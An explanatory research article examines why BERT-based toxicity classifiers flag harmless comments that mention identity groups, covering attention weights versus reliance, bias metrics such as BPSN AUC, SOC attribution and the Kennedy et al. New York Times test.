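# Over-attention to identity words in BERT toxicity classifiers as a source of false positives

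## How does a BERT classifier judge a comment, and how are its false positives measured?

Toxicity classifiers are programs that label online comments as harmful or harmless. Websites use them to remove comments or to decide which ones a moderator should see first. Here the term includes classifiers that target hate speech, abuse or misogyny. Developers build many of them by taking BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, and training it further on comments labelled by hand.

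BERT toxicity classifiers often flag harmless comments that merely mention a social group. A word that names such a group, like "gay", "Muslim" or "women", is an identity term, and a harmless comment labeled toxic is a false positive. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) give the example "As a Muslim woman, I agree", which contains two identity terms and nothing objectionable. A common explanation goes back to *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, in which Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) wrote that hate speech models can be "over-attentive to group identifiers" and neglect the rest of the comment. They meant that the models' verdicts depend too much on the identity terms. "Attention" is also the name of a specific calculation inside BERT, which they did not measure.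 The difference between the two meanings is hard to see without knowing what BERT does with a comment.

### From words to a score

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that first cuts text into tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, but a rarer word such as "Islamophobic" would probably break into several pieces. The example comment becomes nine tokens in the usual lower-case version of BERT: "as", "a", "muslim", "woman", the comma, "i", "agree", and two special tokens that BERT adds to every input, CLS (for "classification") at the front and SEP (for "separator") at the end.

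Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base size of BERT. It is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence when the input has two. At this stage, "muslim" as the fourth token has the same vector in a friendly comment as in a vile one.

The base BERT model has 110 million parameters and twelve layers, which add context to each token's vector. Each layer has twelve attention heads, for a total of 144 in the model, and these move information between tokens. The layer joins its heads' outputs, adds the result to each token's old vector, and runs a small network on each token separately. This design comes from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. After the last layer, each of the nine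 vectors contains information from the whole comment.

The standard classifier uses only one of the nine vectors, the final CLS vector. A linear layer multiplies it by a set of weights to produce one raw number per label. With two labels, the layer has 1,536 weights, which are the only ones added to BERT. Training on labelled comments (fine-tuning) adjusts these weights and all of BERT's existing parameters, so what a classifier learns about "muslim" can be stored in the word's own vector, in any of the heads, or in the last layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that other tokens and the intermediate layers hold useful contextual information that the CLS vector discards.

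Suppose the linear layer gives the example comment 0.9 for "toxic" and 0.1 for "harmless". (All scores for this comment are invented.) The softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their total. The share for "toxic" is e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1), or about 0.69, and this is the toxicity score. A website with a threshold of 0.5 would label the comment toxic, producing a false positive. A website with a threshold of 0.7 would not.

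### What an attention head computes

For each token, a head computes three short vectors from the current long one: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of all tokens, and the comparison decides how much of each token's value it passes on. In symbols, where q is the query, K the set of keys and d the length of these vectors (64 in base BERT):

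attention weights = softmax(qK / √d)

The product qK holds one number per token, the dot product of the query with that token's key. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers from growing so large that softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token. The resulting attention weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

A toy head with d = 4 and four tokens shows the steps. The head is updating CLS, whose query is (1, 0, 1, 2). The dot product with the key of SEP, (2, 1, 0, 1), is 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4, and √d is 2.

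| Token | Key | q·k | Divided by √d | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| muslim | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| agree | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| SEP | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |

More than half of the weight goes to SEP, a token with no meaning of its own. But the head passes on each token's value vector multiplied by its weight, so a token's contribution also depends on the length of that vector. Suppose the value vectors, after the head's final transformation, have length 0.2 for SEP, 1.2 for "muslim" and 0.8 for "agree". Then SEP contributes a vector of length 0.53 × 0.2 = 0.11, "muslim" one of length 0.24 and "agree" one of length 0.16. SEP has the largest weight but contributes less than half as much as "muslim", and "muslim" contributes more than "agree" although their weights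 are equal.

In BERT, a token can receive a large attention weight and still pass on little information, because the weight multiplies a vector that may be short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT before any fine-tuning and recorded both the weights and the lengths of the transformed value vectors. For SEP, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so little information passed. The correlation was weaker for CLS (−0.34) and for commas and periods (−0.25), and almost absent for ordinary words (−0.06). Vector lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times a head's average. So the weight on a word like "muslim" measures the information passed on less precisely than it seems to, but it is far less misleading than the weight on SEP.

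Special tokens take up much of the total attention weight. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on how BERT works, reports that many heads mostly produce one pattern, in which the weight goes to the special tokens CLS and SEP and to punctuation. Many studies exclude the special tokens and look only at weights between words. According to the survey, this is questionable if the special tokens affect the output.

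Correctly measuring how much one attention head passes on from "muslim" is not enough to determine how the word affects the final score. A vector has a direction as well as a length, so "muslim" could raise the score, lower it, or change something that the last layer never uses. Each layer also mixes information between positions. By the sixth layer, the vector at "woman" already carries information from "muslim", so a large attention weight on that position is not just a weight on the word "woman".

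### Two things called "attention"

If replacing "Muslim" with "tall" in the example lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.35, the drop measures the classifier's reliance on the word, which is how much the score changes when someone removes or replaces it. Anyone who can submit comments and read scores can measure reliance. It is a property of the whole classifier, whereas an attention weight belongs to one head in one layer. For the nine tokens of the example, base BERT computes 81 attention weights per head, or 11,664 in all, and no formula converts them into the drop of 0.34.

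The literature uses "attention" to mean both a model's reliance on a word and its attention weights. Kennedy and colleagues called models over-attentive, and their evidence for BERT was the SOC score, which measures reliance by blanking a word out in varied surroundings. They also report that their training method reduces "the attention given to group identifiers", again measured by SOC. Attanasio and colleagues use the term for attention weights. They write that individual terms become "over-attentioned", and they measure how widely each token spreads its weights (its attention entropy). They treat each weight as a measure of a token's contribution to the new representation. The results of Kobayashi and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption, at least for special tokens, which the entropy calculation includes.

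In *HateXplain*, a collection of about 20,000 posts, annotators highlighted the words that justified a label of hateful or offensive. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) call these highlights "human attention", convert them into numbers, and train BERT's final-layer attention weights from CLS to match them. "Attention" in that study can therefore mean a person's reasons or a model's weights.

A classifier may rely heavily on "Muslim" even though no single attention head gives the word much weight, because information about it reaches CLS by several routes. It may also give the word large weights but make little use of it in the verdict. Large weights on identity terms are therefore not enough to show that verdicts depend on them. If a new training method spreads the weights more evenly, researchers still need to check whether the classifier relies less on those terms, and then whether it produces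 fewer false positives.

A classifier can also be right to rely on an identity term. "I hate all Muslims" should get a higher toxicity score than "I hate all Mondays", and only the last word differs. Finding out whether a classifier goes wrong therefore requires counting its errors.

### Unintended bias and the trouble with thresholds

Much of this research uses a definition from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They define a model as having unintended bias if it performs better for comments with some identity terms than for comments with others. The word "unintended" distinguishes this from the intended bias of every toxicity classifier, which is to score toxic comments higher than harmless ones. Their models were convolutional networks, an older design than BERT, but the definition applies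 to both because it refers only to a model's performance.

They distinguished bias from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. For example, a model might give high scores to every comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people who want to discuss gay life are at a disadvantage. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish as they go, comments with the word may appear sooner than others. If they publish in batches, the bias may not disadvantage anyone.

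The obvious way to measure false positives tied to identity words is to compute a false positive rate for each word, which is the share of harmless comments containing it that the classifier labels as toxic. Dixon and colleagues computed this rate for about fifty identity terms and added up the absolute differences between each term's rate and the overall rate. A sum of zero would mean that every term has the same false positive rate.

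This measure depends heavily on the chosen threshold. If three harmless comments containing "Muslim" score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 flags two of them, 0.65 flags one, and 0.75 flags none. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) criticizes earlier measures for this dependence and proposes alternatives based only on how a classifier orders comments.

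### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

The alternatives build on the AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure of classifier performance. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and random scoring would give 0.5. Borkan and colleagues divide the test comments into the subgroup, which contains comments that mention a given group, and the background, which contains the rest. They then compute the AUC for three combinations of comments from these two sets.

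Of these metrics, BPSN AUC matters most for false positives. The name stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic, and it compares toxic comments without the identity term with harmless comments that contain it. Take the three harmless comments again, at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and two toxic comments without "Muslim", at 0.5 and 0.9. The toxic comment at 0.9 scores higher than all three harmless ones, but the toxic comment at 0.5 scores higher than only the one at 0.2. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67, and no threshold can separate the toxic comments from the harmless ones without an error.

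To complete the example, let two toxic comments with the term score 0.8 and 0.95, and two harmless comments without it 0.1 and 0.3.

| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Result in the example | Errors that a low value points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | with the term | with the term | 6 of 6 pairs (1.00) | confusion among comments with the term |
| BPSN AUC | with the term | without the term | 4 of 6 pairs (0.67) | false positives on the term |
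| BNSP AUC | without the term | with the term | 4 of 4 pairs (1.00) | missed toxic comments with the term |

This pattern is typical of a classifier that raises the score whenever the term appears. Among comments containing the term, it still ranks toxic ones above harmless ones, because all their scores rise together. Borkan and colleagues found the same pattern in an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public service for scoring comments. On artificial test sentences with the word "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was only 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not.

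BPSN AUC depends only on how comments are ranked, so it can miss false positives at a given threshold. Suppose harmless comments with an identity term all score 0.55 and toxic comments without it all score 0.9. The BPSN AUC is then 1, but a website with a threshold of 0.5 flags every harmless comment with the term. Borkan and colleagues saw milder upward shifts of this kind for "queer" and "black", whose BPSN AUC was 0.99. They added another measure, the average equality gap, to detect shifts too small to change the ranking.

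A low BPSN AUC also needs checking against the other two measures. In Attanasio and colleagues' Italian misogyny test, plain BERT had an average BPSN AUC of about 0.48, and its subgroup AUC was 0.47. The subgroup figure means that the classifier could not tell the hateful test sentences from the harmless ones, so the low BPSN AUC is poor evidence of a special problem with identity terms.

Researchers usually average the measure over groups, which can hide a poor result for one group. Mathew and colleagues use a generalised mean over ten communities, which gives low values more weight. They raise each value to the power −5, average the results, and raise that average to the power −1/5. If nine communities score 0.8 and one scores 0.5, the ordinary mean is 0.77 and the generalised mean is 0.70.

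### Template test sets

The sentences with "homosexual" came from a template test set. To build such a set, researchers write short frames with a gap, such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___", decide once whether each frame is toxic, and fill the gap with each identity term in turn. Dixon and colleagues used about fifty terms to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Attanasio and colleagues used that set and two smaller ones for misogyny, one with 1,464 English sentences made from 12 terms for women and the other with 1,908 Italian sentences made from 18.

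This method is well suited to detecting whether a classifier treats one term worse than another, because the sentences it compares differ by only one word. If "I love all women" scores 0.7 and "I love all sisters" scores 0.2, the difference must come from that word. The labels are also more dependable than usual, since few people would dispute that "I hate all ___" is toxic whichever group fills the blank.

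The template test set is a poor guide to how often a website's users will meet a false positive. Half of its sentences are toxic, against 8% of the 1.8 million real comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, and real comments are longer and less blunt. They also mention groups without using any listed term, as in "same-sex marriage" or "people who do not believe in any god". Borkan and colleagues found lower values and more variation between groups on the real comments than on the templates, although the groups with the worst values were broadly the same.

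BPSN AUC can miss a bias that affects every group equally when it is computed on template sentences. Every template sentence contains an identity term, so the background for "gay" consists of sentences about other groups, such as Muslims, women and old people. A classifier that adds the same amount to the score for every group would order these sentences correctly and get a good BPSN AUC, but it would still score comments that mention a group higher than comments that mention none.

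The other weakness is that when every term fills the same frames, a rise in the average BPSN AUC over all terms cannot show that false positives in particular became rarer. The average BPSN and BNSP AUCs then both compare the toxic sentences of each term with the harmless sentences of every other term, only grouped differently, so they must be equal. Attanasio and colleagues report 66.62% for both with plain BERT on the English misogyny templates. A rise in this average shows better ordering across terms, but showing that false positives became rarer requires the values for single terms, or false positive rates at a stated threshold.

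Real comments avoid these problems, but those that mention gay people may differ from the rest in topic, length and tone, so a low BPSN AUC no longer isolates the effect of a word. The human labels also contain mistakes. Kennedy and colleagues instead collected New York Times articles that contain identity terms and assumed that, apart from quotations, none contains hate speech, so every article the classifier flags counts as a false positive. This test measures the false positive rate directly on real prose, but newspaper prose differs greatly from a comment like "As a Muslim woman, I agree".

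## How do we know that these classifiers rely heavily on identity words?

The main evidence comes from two measurements by Kennedy and colleagues. They estimated how much each word raises a BERT classifier's score for hate speech, and found "jews", "islam" and "muslim" near the top of the list, alongside slurs. They also tested classifiers on New York Times articles that mention social groups. A BERT classifier trained on posts from the social network Gab flagged about 22% of the articles as hate speech. A word-counting model with no attention layers made slightly more errors on the same articles.

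### The training data and the 25 terms

The classifiers learned from two collections of far-right posts. The larger is the Gab Hate Corpus, a random sample of 27,655 posts from Gab, which has many "alt-right" users. At least three annotators read each post (Kennedy, 2022, *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*), looking for "hate-based rhetoric", which *The (moral) language of hate* defines as language that derogates or dehumanises a protected social group or incites violence against it. Kennedy and colleagues treated a post as hateful if it was labelled "human degradation" or "calls for violence". Their training set had 24,353 posts, of which 2,027 (8%) were hateful. The test set had 1,586 posts, of which 372 were hateful.

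The other collection comes from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), De Gibert, Perez and colleagues split posts from 2002 to 2017 into sentences and labelled a sentence hateful if it deliberately attacked a group because of the group's identity. Kennedy and colleagues trained on 7,896 of these sentences (1,059 hateful) and tested on 1,998 (246 hateful).

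Both definitions of hate require a target group, so hateful posts will often name one.

To find out which terms mattered, Kennedy and colleagues first trained a much simpler classifier on the Gab posts, a logistic regression on a "bag of words". This model ignores word order, learns one weight per word and adds up the weights of the words in a post, after an adjustment (TF-IDF) that makes very common words count for less. They then picked 25 words by hand from those with the largest weights. These include "muslim", "jews", "gay", "women" and "white", as well as a few words that name no group, such as "race", "religion" and "allah". For Stormfront, they kept the ten that were also top features of a linear model trained on that dataset, among them "black", "mexican" and "homosexual".

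Kennedy and colleagues studied terms that a simple model had already linked to hate on Gab, so they could not show how a classifier treats identity terms in general. Their list of terms does not include "Christian", "asian" or "chinese".

### The SOC score

The weights of a linear model show directly how much it relies on each word. BERT has no single weight for each word, because the effect of "muslim" on its score can change with the words around it. Kennedy and colleagues therefore used Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), a method introduced in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019). SOC needs only a classifier's scores.

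SOC uses a raw score s, the classifier's number for "hateful" minus its number for "harmless". For "As a Muslim woman, I agree", the invented numbers 0.9 and 0.1 give an s of 0.8 and a toxicity score of 0.69. An s of 0 corresponds to a toxicity score of 0.5.

The simplest way to measure reliance on a word is to blank it out and see how far s falls, which researchers call occlusion. BERT has a special token, PAD, that normally fills short inputs up to a fixed length, and occlusion puts this token in the word's place. For a comment x and a word w:

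occlusion score of w = s(x) − s(x with PAD in place of w)

The result of occluding a word depends on the neighbouring words. Jin and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier applied to a negative review that contains "not interesting". Blanking out "interesting" makes the text less negative, so occlusion counts it as a negative word, which is correct for that sentence but misleading about the word in general.

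SOC varies the neighbours to remove this dependence. A language model proposes new words for the positions around w, while w and any words further away stay the same. For each of these K versions of the comment, SOC computes s with w in place and again with PAD, and then averages the differences:

SOC score of w = (1/K) × the sum over all versions xₖ of [s(xₖ) − s(xₖ with PAD in place of w)]

Kennedy and colleagues used 20 versions and a window of 20 words, about the average length of a hateful Stormfront sentence. The example below has three versions and replaces one word on each side of "Muslim". Its scores are invented.

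| Version of the comment | s with "Muslim" | s with PAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a Muslim woman, I agree (original) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| As a Muslim man, I agree | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| As your Muslim neighbour, I agree | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| As another Muslim voter, I agree | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The SOC score is the average over the three sampled versions, (1.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 1.0. Plain occlusion on the original comment gives only 0.6, because "woman" also raises the score and keeps it high when "Muslim" is missing. Blanking out one token at a time has this weakness because another token may become more important once the first is gone, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes.

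Adding 1.0 to s multiplies the odds of "hateful" by e, or about 2.7. This would raise a comment with a toxicity score of 0.45 to 0.69, past a threshold of 0.5, but would raise a comment with a score of 0.05 only to 0.13. The same reliance on a word can therefore cause a false positive in one comment but not in another.

Because SOC scores are averages, a high score shows that a word matters on average, but not that the classifier ignores context. Suppose "muslim" raises s by 3 in hostile surroundings and lowers it by 1 in friendly ones. If half the sampled versions are hostile, its SOC score is 1.0, the same as for a word that adds 1.0 everywhere.

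The average also depends on which neighbouring words the language model generates. Jin and colleagues trained their language model on the same texts as the classifier. A model trained on Gab would surround "muslim" with words typical of Gab posts about Muslims, so the SOC score might be a poor measure of the word's effect in a friendly comment.

Jin and colleagues compared SOC scores with the weights of a linear bag-of-words model, assuming that an accurate linear model captures each word's general importance. For BERT trained on film reviews, the correlation with those weights was 0.63 for SOC and 0.22 for plain occlusion. SOC also agreed better than plain occlusion with people's ratings of phrases (0.66 against 0.41). The comparison with a linear model favours SOC somewhat, because a linear model gives a word the same weight everywhere and SOC averages over different surrounding words.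 The human ratings are a more independent check, but they concern sentiment in film reviews, not hate speech.

### What padding out a word can distort

During ordinary fine-tuning, PAD tokens never appear in the middle of a sentence. When replacing a word with PAD lowers s, part of the drop may therefore come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the word.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated that replacing a word with padding can make it seem more important than it is. When the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" was replaced with PAD, the predicted probability that the review was positive dropped from 0.979 to 0.890, although the comma expresses no sentiment. Kim and colleagues then tried replacing each word with many likely alternatives and averaging the results. Across 500 explanations, neutral words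 had an average importance of 0.175 with padding but only 0.053 with the alternatives. They note that SOC has the same problem because it samples realistic neighbours but still replaces the word itself with padding.

Deleting a word can also distort the results by making the sentence ungrammatical. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) describes a hypothetical sentiment classifier that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. Its score for "It's a masterpiece" would fall after almost any deletion, so even "a" would look like a positive word.

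Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that chance also affects such scores. A classifier trained without blanked-out text has not learned how to respond to it, so its response depends partly on the random numbers from which training started. They propose including blanked-out texts in the training data, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Kennedy and colleagues did not train their plain BERT classifiers this way.

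These objections make the size of a single SOC score unreliable, but they affect a ranking less. The order of words could change only if padding inflated some scores more than others, which it probably does. Kim and colleagues point out that models tend to become less confident when the input is strange. In a post classified as hateful, replacing any word with padding would then lower s and make that word look somewhat hateful. This could raise the scores of identity terms if they appear mostly in such posts. But it would also raise the scores of the ordinary words beside them, so this effect alone seems unlikely to put "jews" near the top of a list of several thousand words.

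### Which words scored highest

Kennedy and colleagues computed SOC scores on the Gab test posts and averaged them for each word. They published the top 20 words for plain BERT, but not the scores. The full ranking has at least about 5,600 words, because one word that later moved up the list started near that rank.

| Kind of word | Ranks in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Slurs and dated racial terms | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 16, 19 |
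| Terms from the list of 25 | "jews" 6, "islam" 11, "homosexuality" 12, "mexican" 18, "muslim" 20 |
| Other words connected with Islam | "mosques" 4, "muhammad" 15 |
| Other words | "nihon" 8, "nuke" 13, "niro" 14, "nitrous" 17 |

The classifier relied on the word "mosques" more than on several slurs, which are a sign of hostility in most posts. "Mosques" only names a type of building, so this is good evidence that the classifier had linked a topic with hate.

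The other 20 terms on the list, including "gay", "women", "black" and "white", did not make the top 20. Without the scores, we can't tell how close they came. The ranking is therefore better evidence of heavy reliance on a few terms, most of them about Jews and Muslims, than on identity terms as a whole.

"Nihon", "niro" and "nitrous" are surprising entries for a list of hateful words, but all three begin with the same two letters as the top-ranked slur. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so a likely explanation is that these words share a piece with the slur and the classifier learned to treat that piece as hateful. They are also so rare that their averages may come from a single post. A high average SOC score can therefore reflect how BERT splits words, although "jews" and "muslim" are too common for this to explain their ranks.

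If most Gab posts about Jews are hateful, relying on the word "jews" improves a classifier's accuracy on Gab. To test whether it does harm elsewhere, Kennedy and colleagues needed texts that mention the same groups without hatred.

### The New York Times test

Kennedy and colleagues took about 500 New York Times texts for each of the 25 terms, 12,500 in all. They assumed every text was harmless, so the false positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy. For the Stormfront classifiers, they used only the 5,000 texts containing the ten Stormfront terms.

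BERT trained on Gab had an accuracy of 77.79%, so it flagged about 22% of the texts, or nearly 2,800. BERT trained on Stormfront had an accuracy of 92.29% and flagged about 8%.

These figures are averages over ten training runs. For Gab, the standard deviation was 4.8 points, so a single classifier would typically flag between 17% and 27% of the texts. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with the original code and data and got an accuracy of 70.48% for Gab, or about 30% false positives. The difference from the original result is too large to attribute to chance variation between runs, and they suggest that their different computing setup may explain it. Their Stormfront result, 91.87%, was close to the original. The repeat experiment therefore reproduced the high false positive rate after training on Gab, but not its exact size.

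It is reasonable to assume that the articles are harmless, but a report about an attack may quote the attacker, and a classifier that flags the quotation has found real hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues do not say how often the articles contain such quotations. Hateful quotations could explain the whole result only if more than one text in five contained one, which is implausible for a newspaper.

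The length of the texts may matter less than the word "articles" suggests. Kennedy and colleagues did not have the right to release the collection, but the instructions in their *Official code release for ACL 2020 paper Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers* include one sample item, two sentences about Wahhabism in Saudi Arabia. If the other items are similar in length, they are not much longer than a long social media post.

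A more serious problem is that the test has no control group. Kennedy and colleagues did not run the classifiers on New York Times texts without the 25 terms, so the 22% mixes the effect of the terms with that of everything else in the articles. Newspapers often mention groups when they report on conflict. One text that BERT wrongly flagged says that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". It contains "Africans" and "black", but also "threatening" and "hatred", and we cannot tell from the verdict alone which words were responsible.

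The training method also made false positives more likely in general. Because hateful posts were rare, Kennedy and colleagues counted each one ten times as heavily as a harmless post in the Gab training, and eight times in the Stormfront training. Hateful posts then made up nearly half of the Gab training data by weight, and more than half of the Stormfront data. A classifier trained this way will flag more texts of every kind than one trained on data in which 8% of posts are hateful. But the weighting can't explain why the Gab classifier did so much worse than the Stormfront one, which had similar weighting.

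### The same errors without attention layers

Kennedy and colleagues also ran the New York Times test on the bag-of-words model. This model has no attention layers, so its results are relevant to the question of attention. It only adds up one number per word, and "muslim" contributes the same amount to "I hate every Muslim" as to "I thank every Muslim", apart from small adjustments for word frequency.

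The table compares the false positive rates of the two models. The New York Times figures follow directly from the reported accuracies. The rates on harmless posts from each model's own test set are approximate, calculated from the model's reported precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that it flags).

| Training data | Model | False positives on harmless posts from the same site | False positives on New York Times texts |
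|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Bag of words | 10% | 24.4% |
| Gab | BERT | 9% | 22.2% |
| Stormfront | Bag of words | 14% | 33.2% |
| Stormfront | BERT | 6% | 7.7% |

After training on Gab, the two models performed almost equally badly on newspaper texts. They differed by about two points, less than half the standard deviation across BERT's training runs. Both flagged newspaper texts more than twice as often as harmless Gab posts, even though the newspaper texts are surely less hostile. This would be expected if the models relied heavily on identity terms, since every newspaper text contains one and many Gab posts do not.

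The bag-of-words model gives more direct evidence of the terms' role. When Kennedy and colleagues removed all 25 identity terms from its training and test texts, its false positive rate on the newspaper texts fell from 24% to 10%, though it also became worse at detecting hate speech on Gab. More than half of its false positives therefore depended on those terms.

After training on Stormfront, BERT produced 8% false positives, compared with 33% for the bag-of-words model. BERT's ability to use word order and what it learned about English before fine-tuning may each have helped. Identity terms in newspapers don't explain the whole gap, because the bag-of-words model also flagged more than twice as many harmless Stormfront sentences as BERT did.

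These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the attention mechanism causes the problem. A model without attention layers has the same fault, and in one of the two comparisons its fault was much more severe than BERT's. BERT's false positive rate also varied from 8% to 22% although its design stayed the same. The classifiers' training data is the more obvious difference, although the test texts also differed because the Stormfront test used only ten of the terms.

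The comparison shows that we cannot infer a fault in BERT's attention layers from its false positives on identity terms. It does not prove that attention plays no part. Any influence of "muslim" on the final CLS vector must pass through the attention heads, but so must the influence of "agree" and every other word in a comment. Two models can also make the same number of errors for different reasons, and Kennedy and colleagues do not report whether BERT and the bag-of-words model flagged the same articles.

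### How "over-attentive" entered the literature

When introducing the New York Times test, Kennedy and colleagues write that hate speech models can be "over-attentive" to group identifiers, and say they saw this through "feature analysis and a post-hoc explanation approach". The feature analysis is their inspection of the linear model's weights, and the explanation approach is SOC. "Over-attentive" therefore describes a bag-of-words model as well as BERT, and cannot refer to attention weights, which only BERT has. Their term elsewhere in the paper, "over-sensitivity", fits their measurements better.

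Their measurements give less support to the other half of the claim, that the models neglect context. SOC averages over the context, and the New York Times test counts errors without showing their cause. The bag-of-words model neglects context by design, but we need separate evidence to show that BERT does too.

Later papers repeated the claim in wording that is easy to misread as a statement about attention heads. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) write in *SS-BERT* that Kennedy and colleagues found BERT to be "over-attentive to identity terms and neglecting the context". They also write that several earlier studies found toxicity classifiers to "assign too much attention" to identity terms. One of these studies, by Dixon and colleagues, used convolutional networks that had no attention heads. Purohit and colleagues also restate the claim, but call the classifiers "over-sensitive".

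Zhao and colleagues reused the 25 terms and looked at the errors of BERT classifiers on four datasets from Stormfront, Twitter and Wikipedia. BERT flagged harmless comments such as "men and women are segregated in mosques" and one in which a gay man invites others to chat. These are real comments rather than templates or newspaper prose, so they show that the errors also occur on the kind of text for which people build such classifiers. But Zhao and colleagues chose them as illustrations. They did not replace the identity terms to see whether the classifications changed, and they did not measure attention weights either.

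Their data also show that a list of 25 terms covers just part of the problem. Only 4% to 21% of the comments in the four datasets contained any of the terms. Their modified classifier still made errors on comments with terms not on the list, such as a harmless remark about "african" poachers.

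## Do the classifiers ignore the words around an identity term?

Classifiers sometimes ignore the words around an identity term, depending on the term. In the most direct test, five of six BERT classifiers usually still labeled a sentence about Muslims toxic after a program had replaced other words in it with harmless text. For sentences about women, four of the six usually changed their label. Even when the surrounding words affect the label, classifiers often interpret them incorrectly, for example by labeling "No Muslim deserves to die" as hate.

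A classifier can rely heavily on a word without ignoring its context. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the raw score s for "Muslim" and subtracts 3 for "agree". It relies heavily on the identity term, but it also uses the context and does not flag "As a Muslim woman, I agree". Because SOC scores are averages, they cannot be used to distinguish heavy reliance on a word from neglect of its context.

### Necessity and sufficiency

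*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which a word can be "important" to a verdict. A word has high necessity if changing it would change the verdict, and high sufficiency if the verdict would stay the same when the other words were changed. A classifier that ignores context will give identity terms high sufficiency.

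Their example is "I hate women". A good hate speech classifier should give "women" high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should also give the word low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

In the formulas, f is the classifier's verdict, w the identity term, w′ some replacement for it, and c a variant of the original comment:

necessity of w = P( f(c with w′ in place of w) = harmless, given that c contains w and f(c) = toxic )

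sufficiency of w = P( f(c with w in place of w′) = toxic, given that c contains w′ and f(c) = harmless )

Necessity measures how often removing the word from a toxic variant makes it harmless, and sufficiency measures how often putting the word into a harmless variant makes it toxic.

Computing necessity and sufficiency exactly for every word would take too long, so Balkır and colleagues estimate them. They first mask random sets of words in the comment, always including "women" when estimating its necessity and never when estimating its sufficiency. A language model then fills each gap with one to seven tokens, producing variants such as "I hate surprises", and they run the classifier on every variant.

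The infilling model is a version of GPT-2 trained on 130,430 harmless comments from Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. It matters that the comments are harmless, because a model trained on all kinds of comments might fill the gap before "women" with an insult, and the classifier would then be right to call the result toxic. Filling the gaps with real words also avoids most of the trouble with PAD tokens, although the variants become less fluent as the number of gaps grows.

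The table works through "I hate women" with invented counts. It leaves out variants in which all three words change.

| Words replaced | Variants | Weight of each | Verdict counted | Variants with that verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women" | 40 | 1 | harmless | 30 |
| "women" and one other word | 20 | 1/2 | harmless | 20 |
| "I" and "hate" | 40 | 1 | toxic | 8 |
| either "I" or "hate" | 20 | 1/2 | toxic | 14 |

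The necessity of "women" is (30 + 20/2) / (40 + 20/2) = 0.80. A variant counts half when another word changed too, because either change could have altered the verdict. The sufficiency is (8 + 14/2) / (40 + 20/2) = 0.30. For sufficiency, a variant counts fully when "women" is the only original word left, and half when a second original word remains, because that word could also have contributed to the verdict. Balkır and colleagues also subtract a baseline prediction, which is zero in this example. A good classifier could have these scores.

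### Six classifiers and two predictions

Balkır and colleagues took their test sentences from HateCheck (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which contains 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats or slurs. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

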